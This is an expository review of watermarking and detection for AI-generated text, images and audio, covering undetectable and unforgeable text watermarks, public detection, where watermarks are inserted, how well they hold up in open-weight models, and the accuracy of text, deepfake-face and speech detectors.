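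Christ, Gunn and Zamir made their watermark undetectable by ensuring that the same tokens never enter the keyed function twice. Their software generates text normally until the text is random enough to be practically unique, then uses that opening as the seed for the rest. Course notes from MIT (2026) explain the idea for a model that writes one bit at a time. The keyed function produces a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the software writes 1 if *u* is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise. The detector adds ln(1/*u*) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − *u*)) for every 0. When both bits are equally likely, marked text averages about 1.69 per bit, compared with 1 for unmarked text. However, changing a single token in the opening destroys the watermark, because the detector can no longer reproduce the numbers.

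Christ and Gunn used pseudorandom error-correcting codes to build a watermark that is undetectable and also survives the replacement of a constant fraction of the tokens. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, producing a codeword that the recipient can decode despite errors. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords also look like random bits to anyone without the key. The software makes each response correlate with a codeword, and the detector tries to decode the response.

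When Zhao and colleagues revised their survey, nobody had turned this idea into a practical text watermark. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) have since built a prototype in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, but it is slow. Generating 600 tokens took 16.4 seconds with the watermark and 5.8 without it, although generating texts in batches lowered the second figure. Detection took another 7.4 seconds because the detector has to run the language model again. The prototype also leaves the first 100 tokens unwatermarked.

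### Robustness against unforgeability

A single watermark test cannot be both robust to small edits and unforgeable. Suppose a marked passage includes the sentence "The bridge is safe", and someone changes it to "The bridge is not safe". A robust test should still detect the watermark, because adding one word should not be enough to remove it. But an unforgeable test should reject the edited passage, because the model never wrote the new sentence and its owner could reasonably object to being blamed for it.

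Zhao and colleagues define unforgeability against an attacker who can query the marked model and also holds the attribution key, *ak*. A watermark is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing content *x* that is not among the model's responses but makes Attribute(*ak*, *x*) true. A low false positive rate does not ensure this, because it applies to content that people produced without trying to fool the test.

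They solve this by using two tests on the same marked text. Detect still works after the text has been edited, while Attribute requires an exact match, which a scheme can enforce by hiding a digital signature in the text. For the edited passage about the bridge, Detect would return true and Attribute would return false. A reader would then have reason to suspect that AI was involved, but no proof that the model was responsible for the wording. But correcting a comma also makes Attribute return false, so a company could disown harmful text that its model had written almost word for word.

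### Attackers and their access

The survey distinguishes three aims of attackers. Removal makes marked content pass as unmarked or corrupts the hidden message, and forgery makes other content pass as marked. The third aim, extracting the secret key, is much harder, but an attacker who succeeds can usually do both of the others. However, attackers often do not need the key. For example, researchers have partly inferred the rule behind a green-red watermark from a large collection of marked and unmarked text.

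Removal attacks fall into three groups: small edits, regeneration with another model, and deleting part of the output. Their success depends on what the attacker has access to, such as samples of watermarked content, an unwatermarked version of the model, or the detector itself. An attacker learns more from a detector that returns an exact score than from one that returns only yes or no, and more from unlimited queries than from a few. Two studies that assume different levels of access can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same watermark and both be correct.

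### Problems the survey left open

One unsolved problem is how to prove that a model generated something. If a user claims to have drawn an AI-generated image, the company that runs the model might reveal its secret key to show that the image contains its watermark. But a dishonest company could take a picture that the user drew and search for a key that makes the detector flag it. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, it would need to try about 33,000 keys on average. The low rate doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to keys chosen independently of the content. (Zhao and colleagues write "false negative rate" here, apparently by mistake.) For some schemes, the company could avoid suspicion by publishing a commitment to its key beforehand, such as a cryptographic hash. The survey leaves a formal definition of proof to future work.

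Most text watermarks depend on individual tokens, so paraphrase or translation can destroy them. Some researchers instead mark whole sentences, generating candidates until they find one whose meaning falls into an allowed category. This method withstands many changes of wording, but it wastes computation on rejected sentences and has no theoretical guarantee. Zhao and colleagues suggest marking the outline or story of a whole document, which might survive translation. In 2026, Aaronson wrote that watermarking underlying concepts "actually seems to work", though still without guarantees. He also cited a theoretical result suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark will be foolproof.

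Watermarks can also threaten privacy. A provider could hide a user's identity in every image they generate. If the user later posted one from an anonymous account, anyone able to decode the watermark could identify them. If the watermark were undetectable, the user could not notice this tracking. Anthropic says that its text watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their chats, but outsiders without the key can't easily check this.

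If a key leaks, the provider needs to replace it. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be easy for most schemes, except those that require retraining or fine-tuning the model. Replacing the key may also mean retraining the detector. *Introducing SynthID Text*, Hugging Face's post announcing the scheme on its model-sharing platform, tells developers to train a detector for each watermark configuration and recommends using at least 10,000 examples. The provider must also keep testing for old keys to recognise older text, and each additional key increases the chance of a false positive.

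Finally, Zhao and colleagues call for a common standard, supported by legislation and international agreements if necessary, so that people do not have to consult a separate detector for each provider.

### Public detection since the survey

The first open problem the survey lists is public attribution, which lets anyone check a watermark without making the watermark easier to forge. A 2023 text scheme already does this by hiding digital signatures in a model's output, but the watermark survives only if a long enough stretch of the text remains unchanged. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a scheme could combine public attribution with strong robustness and still be efficient enough to use.

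In February 2025, Fairoze and colleagues showed that such a watermark is possible for images if suitable components exist. Their design uses an embedding model, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The software signs the list and hides the list and signature in the image. To check a copy, anyone can verify the signature, compute a new list from the copy and compare it with the hidden one. Ordinary compression changes the list only slightly, so a compressed copy still passes.

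Attackers can make very different images produce similar embeddings. One leading embedding model distinguished altered copies from unrelated pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.986. After an attack that changed each colour value by less than 2% of its range, the AUC fell to 0.057, so the model nearly always ranked the pairs in the wrong order. Limited watermark capacity is a smaller obstacle. One publicly available image watermark could carry about 200 bits, less than half the length of a common digital signature, but Fairoze and colleagues expect capacities to grow.

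Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, use cryptography instead of a neural network. They also relax the definition of unforgeability to allow small changes to the model's text, while still requiring that an attacker can't produce marked text that is *far* from everything the model wrote. Under this definition, a single test can be both robust and unforgeable.

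Their software divides a response into blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next one. The signature covers a hash that reveals whether two blocks differ in only a few places. A checker extracts the signature from one block and tests whether the previous block is close enough to the version the model wrote.

This definition still allows small changes that reverse the meaning. Replacing "now" with "not" in "The bridge is now safe" changes one word, so the passage could still pass. Lin and colleagues therefore add a way to recover the model's original wording from the edited text. A reader could then see the change, which is probably more useful than a verdict of true or false.

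The scheme remains theoretical. It tolerates substitutions but not insertions, because an extra word shifts everything after it. It also requires fairly unpredictable text. The version with a secret key tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the text, but for the public version, which anyone can check, the guaranteed fraction shrinks towards zero as the security level rises.

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes between public detection, which lets anyone run the test, and public verifiability, which also allows only authorised parties to create valid watermarks. The scheme is designed to provide public verifiability using a registry.

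Huang and colleagues consider open access to a detector dangerous. Besides helping people remove watermarks, it could let an employer test confidential drafts, or a stranger scan a person's posts to learn what they use AI for. Their system issues detection keys that work only for certain kinds of content. A conference could, for example, give each area chair a key for papers in that chair's field. In tests of the prototype with five topics, a key detected 86–98% of marked texts on its own topic but also flagged 14–33% of texts on other topics, which Huang and colleagues attribute to false positives in the underlying code. These error rates are too high to justify using the prototype to accuse an author.

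Milis and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They tested a two-key version of Aaronson's method. Rephrasing removed the watermark from 82% of texts even when the attacker had no detector. With a public detector that answered only yes or no, the figure rose to 93%, while fewer than 1% of forgeries succeeded. When the detector showed a score for every token, one type of forgery succeeded almost half the time. On this evidence, keeping a detector secret does little to prevent removal, and the strongest reason to withhold detailed scores is to prevent forgery.

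They suggest publishing only one of the two keys. The software picks a key at random for each token, so both keys should give similar scores on genuine text. An attacker guided by the public detector changes mainly the public score. The company can then compute

*T* = *S*(public) − *S*(private)

where each *S* is the total score under one key. A value of *T* far above zero suggests forgery, and one far below zero suggests removal. In their experiments, the strongest forgeries fooled the main watermark test on almost every text, but this second test caught most of them.

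Splitting the key gives the public detector a weaker signal, because each key applies to only half the tokens. Only the company can compare the two scores, so a member of the public who finds a watermark must still ask the company whether it is genuine. The method also depends on keeping one key secret and offers no cryptographic proof against forgery. Milis and colleagues found no cryptographic scheme that was robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, so the survey's question was still open in October 2026.

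Companies have kept their text detectors restricted. Aaronson complains that Google's limits on SynthID made it of little use to academics who want to check students' work, and he mostly refers them to a commercial detector that does not use watermarks. He understood that anyone could check for Claude's watermark. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described watermark detection as a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and for selected businesses. The company plans to expand access over time.

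## Classifying watermarks by where they are added

Green-red and Gumbel watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the language model. Users can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training), without that software.

Fernandez and colleagues sort watermarks by where they are added. *Post-hoc* methods add the watermark to finished content. *Out-of-model* methods add it during generation but leave the model unchanged. *In-model* methods build it into the weights, so the model produces marked content by itself. The researchers consider no single method best for every use.

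The Zhejiang *SoK* describes generation as a supply chain from the training data and prompt, through the model's processing steps, to the output. A developer can insert a watermark at any of these points. The *SoK* classifies watermarks by both insertion point and medium, while Cao's review classifies them by medium alone.

### Marking finished content

Many post-hoc image watermarks follow HiDDeN, a 2018 design with two neural networks. An encoder takes an image and a message and returns a slightly altered image, and a decoder tries to read the message from that image. Training compresses, crops or otherwise damages the marked image before it reaches the decoder, so the two networks learn a pattern that survives such damage.

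Google's SynthID-Image has the same structure. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write the training goal in roughly this form:

minimise over *f*, *g*: E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*, *c*))), *c*)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *c*)) ≤ ε

Here *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* an image, *c* the message and τ a randomly chosen edit. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder misreads the message, and E averages it over images, messages and edits. The distance *d* measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and ε, the largest difference allowed, sets the trade-off between robustness and visibility that NIST describes. Google solves detection separately from reading the message.

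Google chose a post-hoc design for SynthID-Image mainly because it needed one watermark for all its image generators, including future ones. A watermark tied to a particular generator might need a new detector for every version. With SynthID-Image, the message in the watermark can identify the generator instead. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Post-hoc marking takes extra computing time, which Google tries to keep to a single-digit percentage of the time needed to generate the image. Detection speed may matter more, because Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of what people share online, and therefore to run far more often than encoders. The watermark also always changes the picture. During development, team members try to pick out the marked version when shown both side by side. The target is a success rate between 40% and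 60%, which is close to guessing. Logos, black-and-white photographs and other pictures with few colours are the hardest to mark invisibly. Leaving some of them unmarked would improve the overall balance between quality and robustness, but a missing watermark would then be even weaker evidence that a picture is not AI-generated.

The same approach works for sound. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis written partly at Meta, includes work on AudioSeal, a watermark for detecting cloned voices. Its encoder adds a faint signal to speech, and its detector checks each moment of the recording rather than the file as a whole, so it can locate a cloned sentence inserted into a genuine interview. Detectors for older audio watermarks often had to find where the hidden message began, and an attacker could disrupt this by changing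 the speed or pitch. The version in the thesis carries no message, so it can show that speech is marked but not who made it.

Post-hoc marking does not require access to the generator's internals, but it does need the cooperation of whoever runs the encoder. With an open-weight model, that person may be the user who wants to avoid the watermark. Vienne's *Watermarking Generative AI* gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022. Its original watermark was a step in the published code, and users could disable it by commenting out one line.

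### Marking during generation

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Tree-Ring, a scheme from 2023, hides its watermark in the starting noise:

1. The software draws random noise and adds a pattern of rings to its frequency representation, which describes the noise as a mixture of coarse and fine waves.
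2. The model turns the noise into a picture as usual.
3. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards and estimates the noise it started from.
4. The detector looks for the rings in that estimate.

Rings are useful because a circle looks the same after rotation. The pattern also influences the whole composition, so there is no unmarked original. The removal proof in NIST's overview therefore does not apply.

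Another scheme replaces the rings with one of Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes. The software chooses a codeword and uses it to set the sign of each value in the starting noise. The detector estimates that noise and decodes its signs.

Changing the noise adds almost no computation to generation, but detection requires a lot because it runs diffusion backwards. Gowal and colleagues consider this a serious drawback because they expect detectors to run often. They also warn that marking during generation can make a model's pictures less varied, which is very hard to test for. Fernandez nevertheless considers marking during generation more robust and secure than post-hoc marking. Google's published benchmark does not settle the disagreement, because it compares SynthID only with other post-hoc methods.

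SynthID's text version also adds its watermark during generation, using a method called tournament sampling, which Souverain (2025) outlines in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter the tournament several times. A keyed function gives the candidates pseudorandom scores based on the recent context. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins each match, and the model writes the token that wins the last round.

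In the soup example, where the model gives "hot" a 90% probability and "warm" 10%, suppose the tournament has only two entrants. If the key gives "warm" the higher score, "warm" has a 19% chance of winning, because it loses only when both entrants are "hot". If the key gives "hot" the higher score, "warm" has a 1% chance, because it wins only when both entrants are "warm". The average over keys is 10%, the same as the model's original probability for "warm". As with the Gumbel watermark, the detector recalculates the scores and checks for unusually high ones.

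"SynthID" is therefore a brand name for at least two different mechanisms, so evidence that the image version survives compression has no bearing on whether the text version survives paraphrasing.

All these out-of-model schemes rely on the organisation running the model to apply the watermark. If the weights are public, users can avoid the watermark by drawing their own noise or choosing tokens with their own software.

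### Marking through the weights

Fernandez and others developed Stable Signature partly in response to the weakness in Stable Diffusion. It changes the model itself by putting the watermark in the latent decoder. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed representation of the image, and the latent decoder then turns that representation into pixels.

The developer first trains a watermark encoder and a message reader, much as in HiDDeN, then discards the encoder, picks a fixed message and fine-tunes the latent decoder. Fine-tuning rewards the decoder for producing pictures from which the message reader can recover the message, and penalises it for departing from the pictures it would have made before. Every picture the decoder produces then carries the message, and there is no separate watermarking step to delete.

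Generation takes no longer than before, but each new message requires more fine-tuning. According to the Zhejiang *SoK*, this is too much fine-tuning for a service that gives every user a different message. Later variants reduce it by adding an adapter that accepts any message. Fernandez classes these as out-of-model because the adapter is another component a user can control.

Developers can also teach a model to produce watermarks by marking its training data. Early image schemes did this, at considerable expense, and San Roman and others have since applied the idea to audio generators.

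In-model marking requires only the developer to co-operate before release. Users need not do anything, or even know that the watermark exists. But they can alter the weights, or swap in an unmarked decoder if one that fits the same image model is already public. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, so a leaked key or a newly discovered attack affects those copies permanently.

### Where the classifications disagree

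The table places seven schemes in the three classifications. Where a survey does not name a scheme, the entry follows from the survey's definitions.

| Scheme | Fernandez and colleagues | Zhejiang *SoK* | Cao |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Post-hoc | Image, added to finished content | Visual |
| SynthID-Image | Post-hoc | Image or video, added to finished content | Visual |
| AudioSeal | Post-hoc | Audio, added to finished content | Audio |
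| Tree-Ring | Out-of-model | Image, during generation, no training | Visual |
| Stable Signature | In-model | Image, during generation, training needed | Visual |
| Green-red | Out-of-model | Text, changes the logits | Text |
| SynthID-Text | Out-of-model | Text, changes the sampling | Text |

Cao's categories are useful to a reader who has a recording and wants to know which watermarks it might contain. They group HiDDeN, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature together, although the three differ in who can switch them off.

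The Zhejiang *SoK* divides image schemes by whether they need training. Its "training-dependent" group includes extra watermarking modules, which a user could remove, and fine-tuned weights, which are harder to undo. The survey describes "plug-and-play" watermarks, which work without retraining the generator, and argues that keeping them outside the model makes them harder to bypass. That may be true when a company runs the model on its own servers, but it makes them easier to bypass in a downloaded model, as the Stable Diffusion example shows.

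Even "post-hoc" has no settled meaning. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) uses the term for a watermark added to the compressed representation before the latent decoder produces pixels. Under Fernandez's definition, this watermark would be out-of-model because generation has not finished when it is added. Gowal and colleagues put Tree-Ring and Stable Signature in the same "ad-hoc" category. The difference between these two methods matters less to Google, which runs its own generators.

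For text, Souverain finds Fernandez's taxonomy incomplete and splits in-process marking into four steps: training the model, editing its weights, changing the next token's probabilities, and choosing the token. This split is more precise, but it leads Souverain to list the Gumbel watermark under changes to the probabilities, which is questionable because the watermark's main attraction is that it leaves them unchanged.

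Fernandez's three stages are the most useful for deciding what to do about open-weight models because they show whether a user can omit the watermark. They do not indicate whether an in-model watermark will survive if users change the weights.

### How durable are watermarks in open-weight models?

Researchers have tried several ways of building a text watermark into a model. One is distillation, in which a new model learns from the watermarked output of another, but this takes a lot of data and computing power. Another adds a fixed bias to the model's last layer so that the model always favors the same tokens, but attackers can work out which tokens those are. *OpenMarkX* (2025) adds that many open models have no bias in that layer, so an added one would be easy to spot and delete.

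GaussMark instead adds small random numbers to some of the model's weights and keeps those numbers as the key. This takes little compute, but detection can be poor. *MarkTune* (2025) improves on GaussMark by fine-tuning the model to strengthen the signal while keeping its output close to good-quality text. Its balance of quality and detectability comes close to that of watermarks added at generation time.

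Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, adapt the green-red method to the weights. A language model's last layer multiplies *h*, a list of numbers representing the text so far, by a matrix *U* to get the logits. OpenStamp adds a second matrix, Δ*W*, so the logits become

*Uh* + Δ*Wh*, where Δ*W* = *GSP*

*P* converts *h* into numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. *S* uses these numbers to select from a fixed set of green lists, usually blending several. *G* contains the lists and raises the logits of the tokens on them. Paraphrasing a passage changes its words but little of its meaning, so the model tends to use similar green lists for both versions.

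The detector compares the marked model with the original:

LLR = (1/*T*) Σ ln[*p*(marked) / *p*(original)]

The sum runs over the *T* tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability one of the models assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. If the watermark raises a token's probability from 10% to 15%, that token contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 8%, the token contributes about −0.22. Marked text contains more of the tokens the watermark favours, so its average is higher.

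On unmodified 7-billion-parameter models, OpenStamp detected at least 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. On one test collection, the detection rates for the two models were 64% and 40% with GaussMark, and 89% and 98% with a distilled green-red watermark.

This method has two important limits. The LLR of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a threshold that gives 1% false positives on one kind of writing may give more on another. Zhao and colleagues' definition rules this out by setting a limit for every possible text. The developer must also keep the original matrix *U* secret, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes models whose original weights are already public. The marked versions of four popular open models they released are therefore better seen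 as demonstrations than as secure deployments.

People who download open models often modify them for ordinary reasons. They may quantise a model (store its weights less precisely to save memory), prune it (set some weights to zero), or fine-tune it on text from their own field. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gloaguen and others that found no existing watermark remained detectable after such changes. Bakshi's team reports that its own watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones.

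In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested how often OpenStamp's watermark could be detected in 64-token passages from modified versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. After quantising the models to eight bits or pruning 30% of their weights, they detected it in 85.6% to 94.8% of passages. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text, detection fell to 28.8% for Llama and 11.6% for Mistral, even though the fine-tuning was not designed to remove the watermark. Longer passages would give the detector more evidence.

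They also explain why some modifications do more damage than others. For a given context, let *d* be the amount by which the watermark shifts each token's logit, and *r* the shift caused by the later modification. For small modifications, the average evidence per token changes by approximately

Cov(*d*, *r*)

This covariance is calculated over the marked model's token probabilities. It is negative when the modification tends to lower the tokens that the watermark raised. A large modification can leave the watermark mostly intact if its shifts are unrelated to *d*. The formula tracked the average loss of evidence from fine-tuning in both models.

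Shekhar and colleagues also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector would miss, but it was 100% in all eight cases they calculated, which is uninformative. The false positive results were better. The detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked passages tested for each model, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, though these passages came from the original models, not human writers.

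*OpenMarkX* aims to make watermarks survive fine-tuning. During training, its developers repeatedly change the weights in a direction that weakens the watermark, so that the model learns a version that withstands such changes. At a false positive rate of 5%, they detected 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best competing methods. This is clear progress, but a test that wrongly flags one in 20 unmarked texts and, after 1,500 steps, misses most marked ones is of little use to a teacher or a newspaper. The results are not directly comparable with those for OpenStamp, which came from different tests.

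Users who leave a model's weights unchanged cannot remove an in-model watermark by deleting a line of code. On current evidence, however, the watermark does not reliably survive fine-tuning, which many users of open models do for other reasons.

### Marking content, models or datasets

A watermark in a model's weights may not be meant to label the model's output. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate techniques by whether they identify generated content, models or datasets. They reserve "watermark" for a signal that someone adds deliberately and checks with a key. Like Ide and colleagues, they use "fingerprint" for characteristics that are already there, such as a model's typical style.

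Content watermarks, including SynthID and OpenStamp, help readers find out where a particular text or picture came from. Model watermarks help developers prove that someone has copied a model. Commonly, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, the developer has evidence of copying, but this method can't show whether the chatbot wrote a particular essay. Researchers have called the method both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking", which Liu and colleagues cite as an example of the confusion in the field. Other ownership marks can be read from the model's weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one for models that run on customers' devices.

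The two purposes can overlap. The Zhejiang *SoK* includes schemes that establish who owns a model by finding a watermark in its output, but excludes schemes whose watermark has to be checked in the model's weights.

Dataset watermarks are meant to show what a model learned from. An illustrator could mark pictures before publishing them, then look for the mark in the output of an image generator that imitates their style. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) found that such marks carried over even when only a small share of the training images had them. But it also presents a method that removes the marks completely without making the images less useful for training. Dataset watermarks may therefore catch only copiers who don't remove them before training.

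Laws on labelling AI-generated content address the first of these purposes. A company that advertises a "watermarked model" may have protected only its own property.

### Open questions and progress

Fernandez, the taxonomy's first author, argues with Level and Furon in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking* that researchers concentrate too much on robustness. They give priority to how people should use and trust detection results, and how different companies' systems can work together. SynthID partly addresses interoperability, since one detector can cover many generators and OpenAI now uses the image watermark too, but it is one company's system rather than a common standard. Cao also lists the lack of standards across media as an open problem, and Souverain found almost no theory of interoperability for text watermarks. The fine-tuning results suggest that robustness remains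 a central problem for open-weight models, whatever its importance for models that companies host themselves.

The Zhejiang *SoK* calls for more efficient ways to repair watermarks that are part of the generation process, because a fix might otherwise require changing an entire model. OpenStamp makes repairs less work by altering only the last layer, although a repair still would not change copies already downloaded. The survey also calls for ways to detect or prevent the use of AI-generated content as training data. Fernandez's thesis shows that language models fine-tuned on watermarked text retain traces of the watermark. Those traces could reveal unauthorised training after the fact but not prevent it.

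The *SoK* also calls for more research on breaking watermarks that shape an image's content, such as Tree-Ring, because most existing removal methods failed against them. NIST's overview, published the same month, already cited successful attacks on some watermarks of this type. Another open question in the *SoK* is the security of models that combine text and speech, which none of the open-weight studies above examined.

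Liu and colleagues want shared benchmarks that fix a list of modifications and report the proportion that a watermark survives. They count a watermark as surviving a modification if its detection rate stays above one chosen limit and its false positive rate stays below another. If the detection limit were 80%, OpenStamp would survive two of the three modifications that Shekhar and colleagues tried, failing only on fine-tuning. At 95%, it would survive none. Such a benchmark would make schemes easier to compare, but its scores would depend heavily on the limits and on whether the list included fine-tuning.

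## Surveys of AI-content detectors

Detectors can examine content that carries no watermark. Most surveys cover only one medium because there are so many detectors, but *Passive Deepfake Detection* (2024) covers several and examines how well detectors work on content from new generators and on altered files.

The newest surveys of text detectors are Alethary and Aliwy's *A Systematic Review of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) and *Human or Machine?* (2026). For fake faces, Le, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Systematization and Benchmarking of Deepfake Detectors*, tested 16 detectors under one framework, but they reviewed literature only up to 2023. The updated version of *From Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (2024) covers work up to March 2025 and adds fakes made with diffusion models. For speech, Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang (2025), in *A Survey on Speech Deepfake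 Detection*, reviewed more than 200 papers published up to March 2024.

### How text detectors work

Surveys usually sort text detection methods into watermarks, zero-shot detectors, trained classifiers and adversarial approaches, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Of these, zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers work on unmarked text.

A zero-shot detector needs no collection of human and AI writing to learn from. Mitchell and others introduced a well-known example, DetectGPT, in 2023. It relies on the fact that a language model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability. Small changes to that text usually lower the probability. Changes to a person's text have no such consistent effect. The test has four steps:

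1. Software computes ln *p*(*x*), the log-probability that the language model assigns to the passage *x*.
2. A second model rewrites a few short stretches of the passage, and repeats this to produce many variants.
3. The software computes the log-probability of each variant and takes the average.
4. It subtracts that average from the original value: *D* = ln *p*(*x*) − average ln *p*(variant).

In an invented example, an AI-written passage has a log-probability of −210 and its variants average −225, so *D* is 15. A human-written passage has a log-probability of −260 and its variants average −262, so *D* is 2. A threshold of 8 would separate them. The method works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but a tester often doesn't know which model that was, or can't get its probabilities, and has to use a different model.

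Trained detectors learn from labelled examples. A developer might fine-tune RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to output *q*, the estimated probability that AI wrote a passage. Training reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *q* for an AI passage and −ln(1 − *q*) for a human one. For a human passage, the penalty is about 0.9 if *q* is 0.6 and about 4.6 if *q* is 0.99, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the output of several models as the basis of many commercial detectors.

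A classifier may score well in training by learning topics or formatting that happen to distinguish the human and AI examples, rather than general features of AI writing. *Sem-Detect* (2026) notes that paraphrasing text with another model also defeats many trained detectors.

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. The company reported that the tool correctly flagged 26% of AI-written passages in a test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, so AI text was only about three times as likely as human text to be flagged. OpenAI also warned that the tool was very unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters.

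Later detectors do better, at least on text that resembles their training data. Alethary and Aliwy found that accuracy averaged 80–99% on such text, and 60–75% when the text came from another field or someone had tried to disguise it. These averages pool studies that used different data, so they are better evidence that performance drops than of how well any particular product works.

Text benchmarks also become outdated quickly. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares several kinds of detector using 23,363 pairs of human and ChatGPT answers and 15,000 pairs of human and Mistral-7B answers. This allows tests across subjects and generators. But Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and the ChatGPT answers are about as old, so good results would be weak evidence that a detector works on text from the models people use in late 2026.

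### Deepfake faces under one framework

Le and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "deepfake detection" and found 4,220 relevant publications from 2019 to 2023. They kept 51 detectors, nearly all from leading conferences, and grouped them by the evidence each one uses:

- 21 look for spatial artefacts within single frames, such as inconsistent lighting or poor blending around a swapped face.
- 15 also compare frames, looking for changes over time that a real face would not show.
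- 8 examine frequencies, meaning the balance of coarse and fine detail.
- 7 use more specialised signs, such as lip movements that do not match the voice.

The type of neural network and the training method divide these groups into 13 smaller ones.

For the benchmark, the team chose detectors whose developers had published trained models and claimed success on unfamiliar deepfakes. The tests used three settings, which differ in how much the testers knew about the fakes. In the "white-box" setting, the team made 196 fake videos itself from footage of consenting actors. The "gray-box" setting used two public collections, CelebDF and DFDC, whose production is only partly documented. The "black-box" setting used 1,896 clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok, with no information about how anyone had made the fakes. (Security researchers normally use these terms for an attacker's knowledge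 of a system.)

The two best detectors averaged an AUC of about 0.98 on the team's own fakes. On the public collections, the average across detectors was 0.79 for CelebDF and 0.69 for DFDC, where the lighting and recording quality are worse. No detector exceeded 0.70 on the clips from the internet. XceptionNet, an older detector, had classified 99% of a standard academic dataset correctly, but its AUC on the internet clips was 0.39, worse than guessing.

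The detectors look much better on another measure from the same test, the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Some detectors scored above 84% on the internet clips, but 1,383 of the 1,896 clips were fake, so a program that flagged every clip would score 84.4%.

Detectors that compare several frames were among the most consistent. Le and colleagues attribute this to deepfake tools altering each frame separately, without preserving continuity between them. Newer video generators that produce all the frames together may not have this weakness. Only five of the 51 detectors were designed for wholly synthetic images, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how well detectors can recognise the output of current image and video generators.

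### Synthetic speech

Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang divide the features that speech detectors use into three kinds. The first consists of hand-designed measurements, mostly of how a sound's energy is spread over its frequencies. The second comes from neural networks, including wav2vec 2.0, which learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech and often gives better results. The third targets a specific clue, such as whether a human vocal tract could have produced the sound. The survey also covers detectors that process the raw recording without a separate feature step.

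Their most informative comparison covers ten detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, the field's standard dataset. Each was tested on held-out ASVspoof recordings and on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake celebrity speech from the internet. Among the eight conventionally trained detectors, the best on In-the-Wild had an equal error rate (EER) of 24.50% there, compared with 0.63% on ASVspoof. The other two used distillation and had EERs of 7.68% and 12.50% on In-the-Wild, so better training can evidently close part of the gap.

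Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detectors on newer fakes. Their English and Spanish benchmark has 53,628 clips, with synthetic speech from ten systems, most of them released or updated in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%, and four had EERs of 47% or more. For Seed-VC, which converts one person's voice into another's, every detector's EER was at least 41%. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) similarly reports that one detector's EER rose from 0.83% on familiar generators to 24.84% when the test included eight unfamiliar ones. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, compared detectors on 14 datasets and also found high error rates on unfamiliar data.

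Detectors often fail on new generators, but results are more encouraging for sounds other than speech. In *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), two baseline systems had equal error rates of 19% and 20% on TangoFlux, an unfamiliar generator. Entries that combined several detectors with different pre-trained features generalised far better.

### Why accuracy falls

A detector learns the differences between the real and fake examples in its training data, and some of those differences come only from how the data was collected. Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang describe an analysis which found that one speech classifier focused on the gaps between words. A new generator with more natural pauses could fool such a classifier even if its voices were no better.

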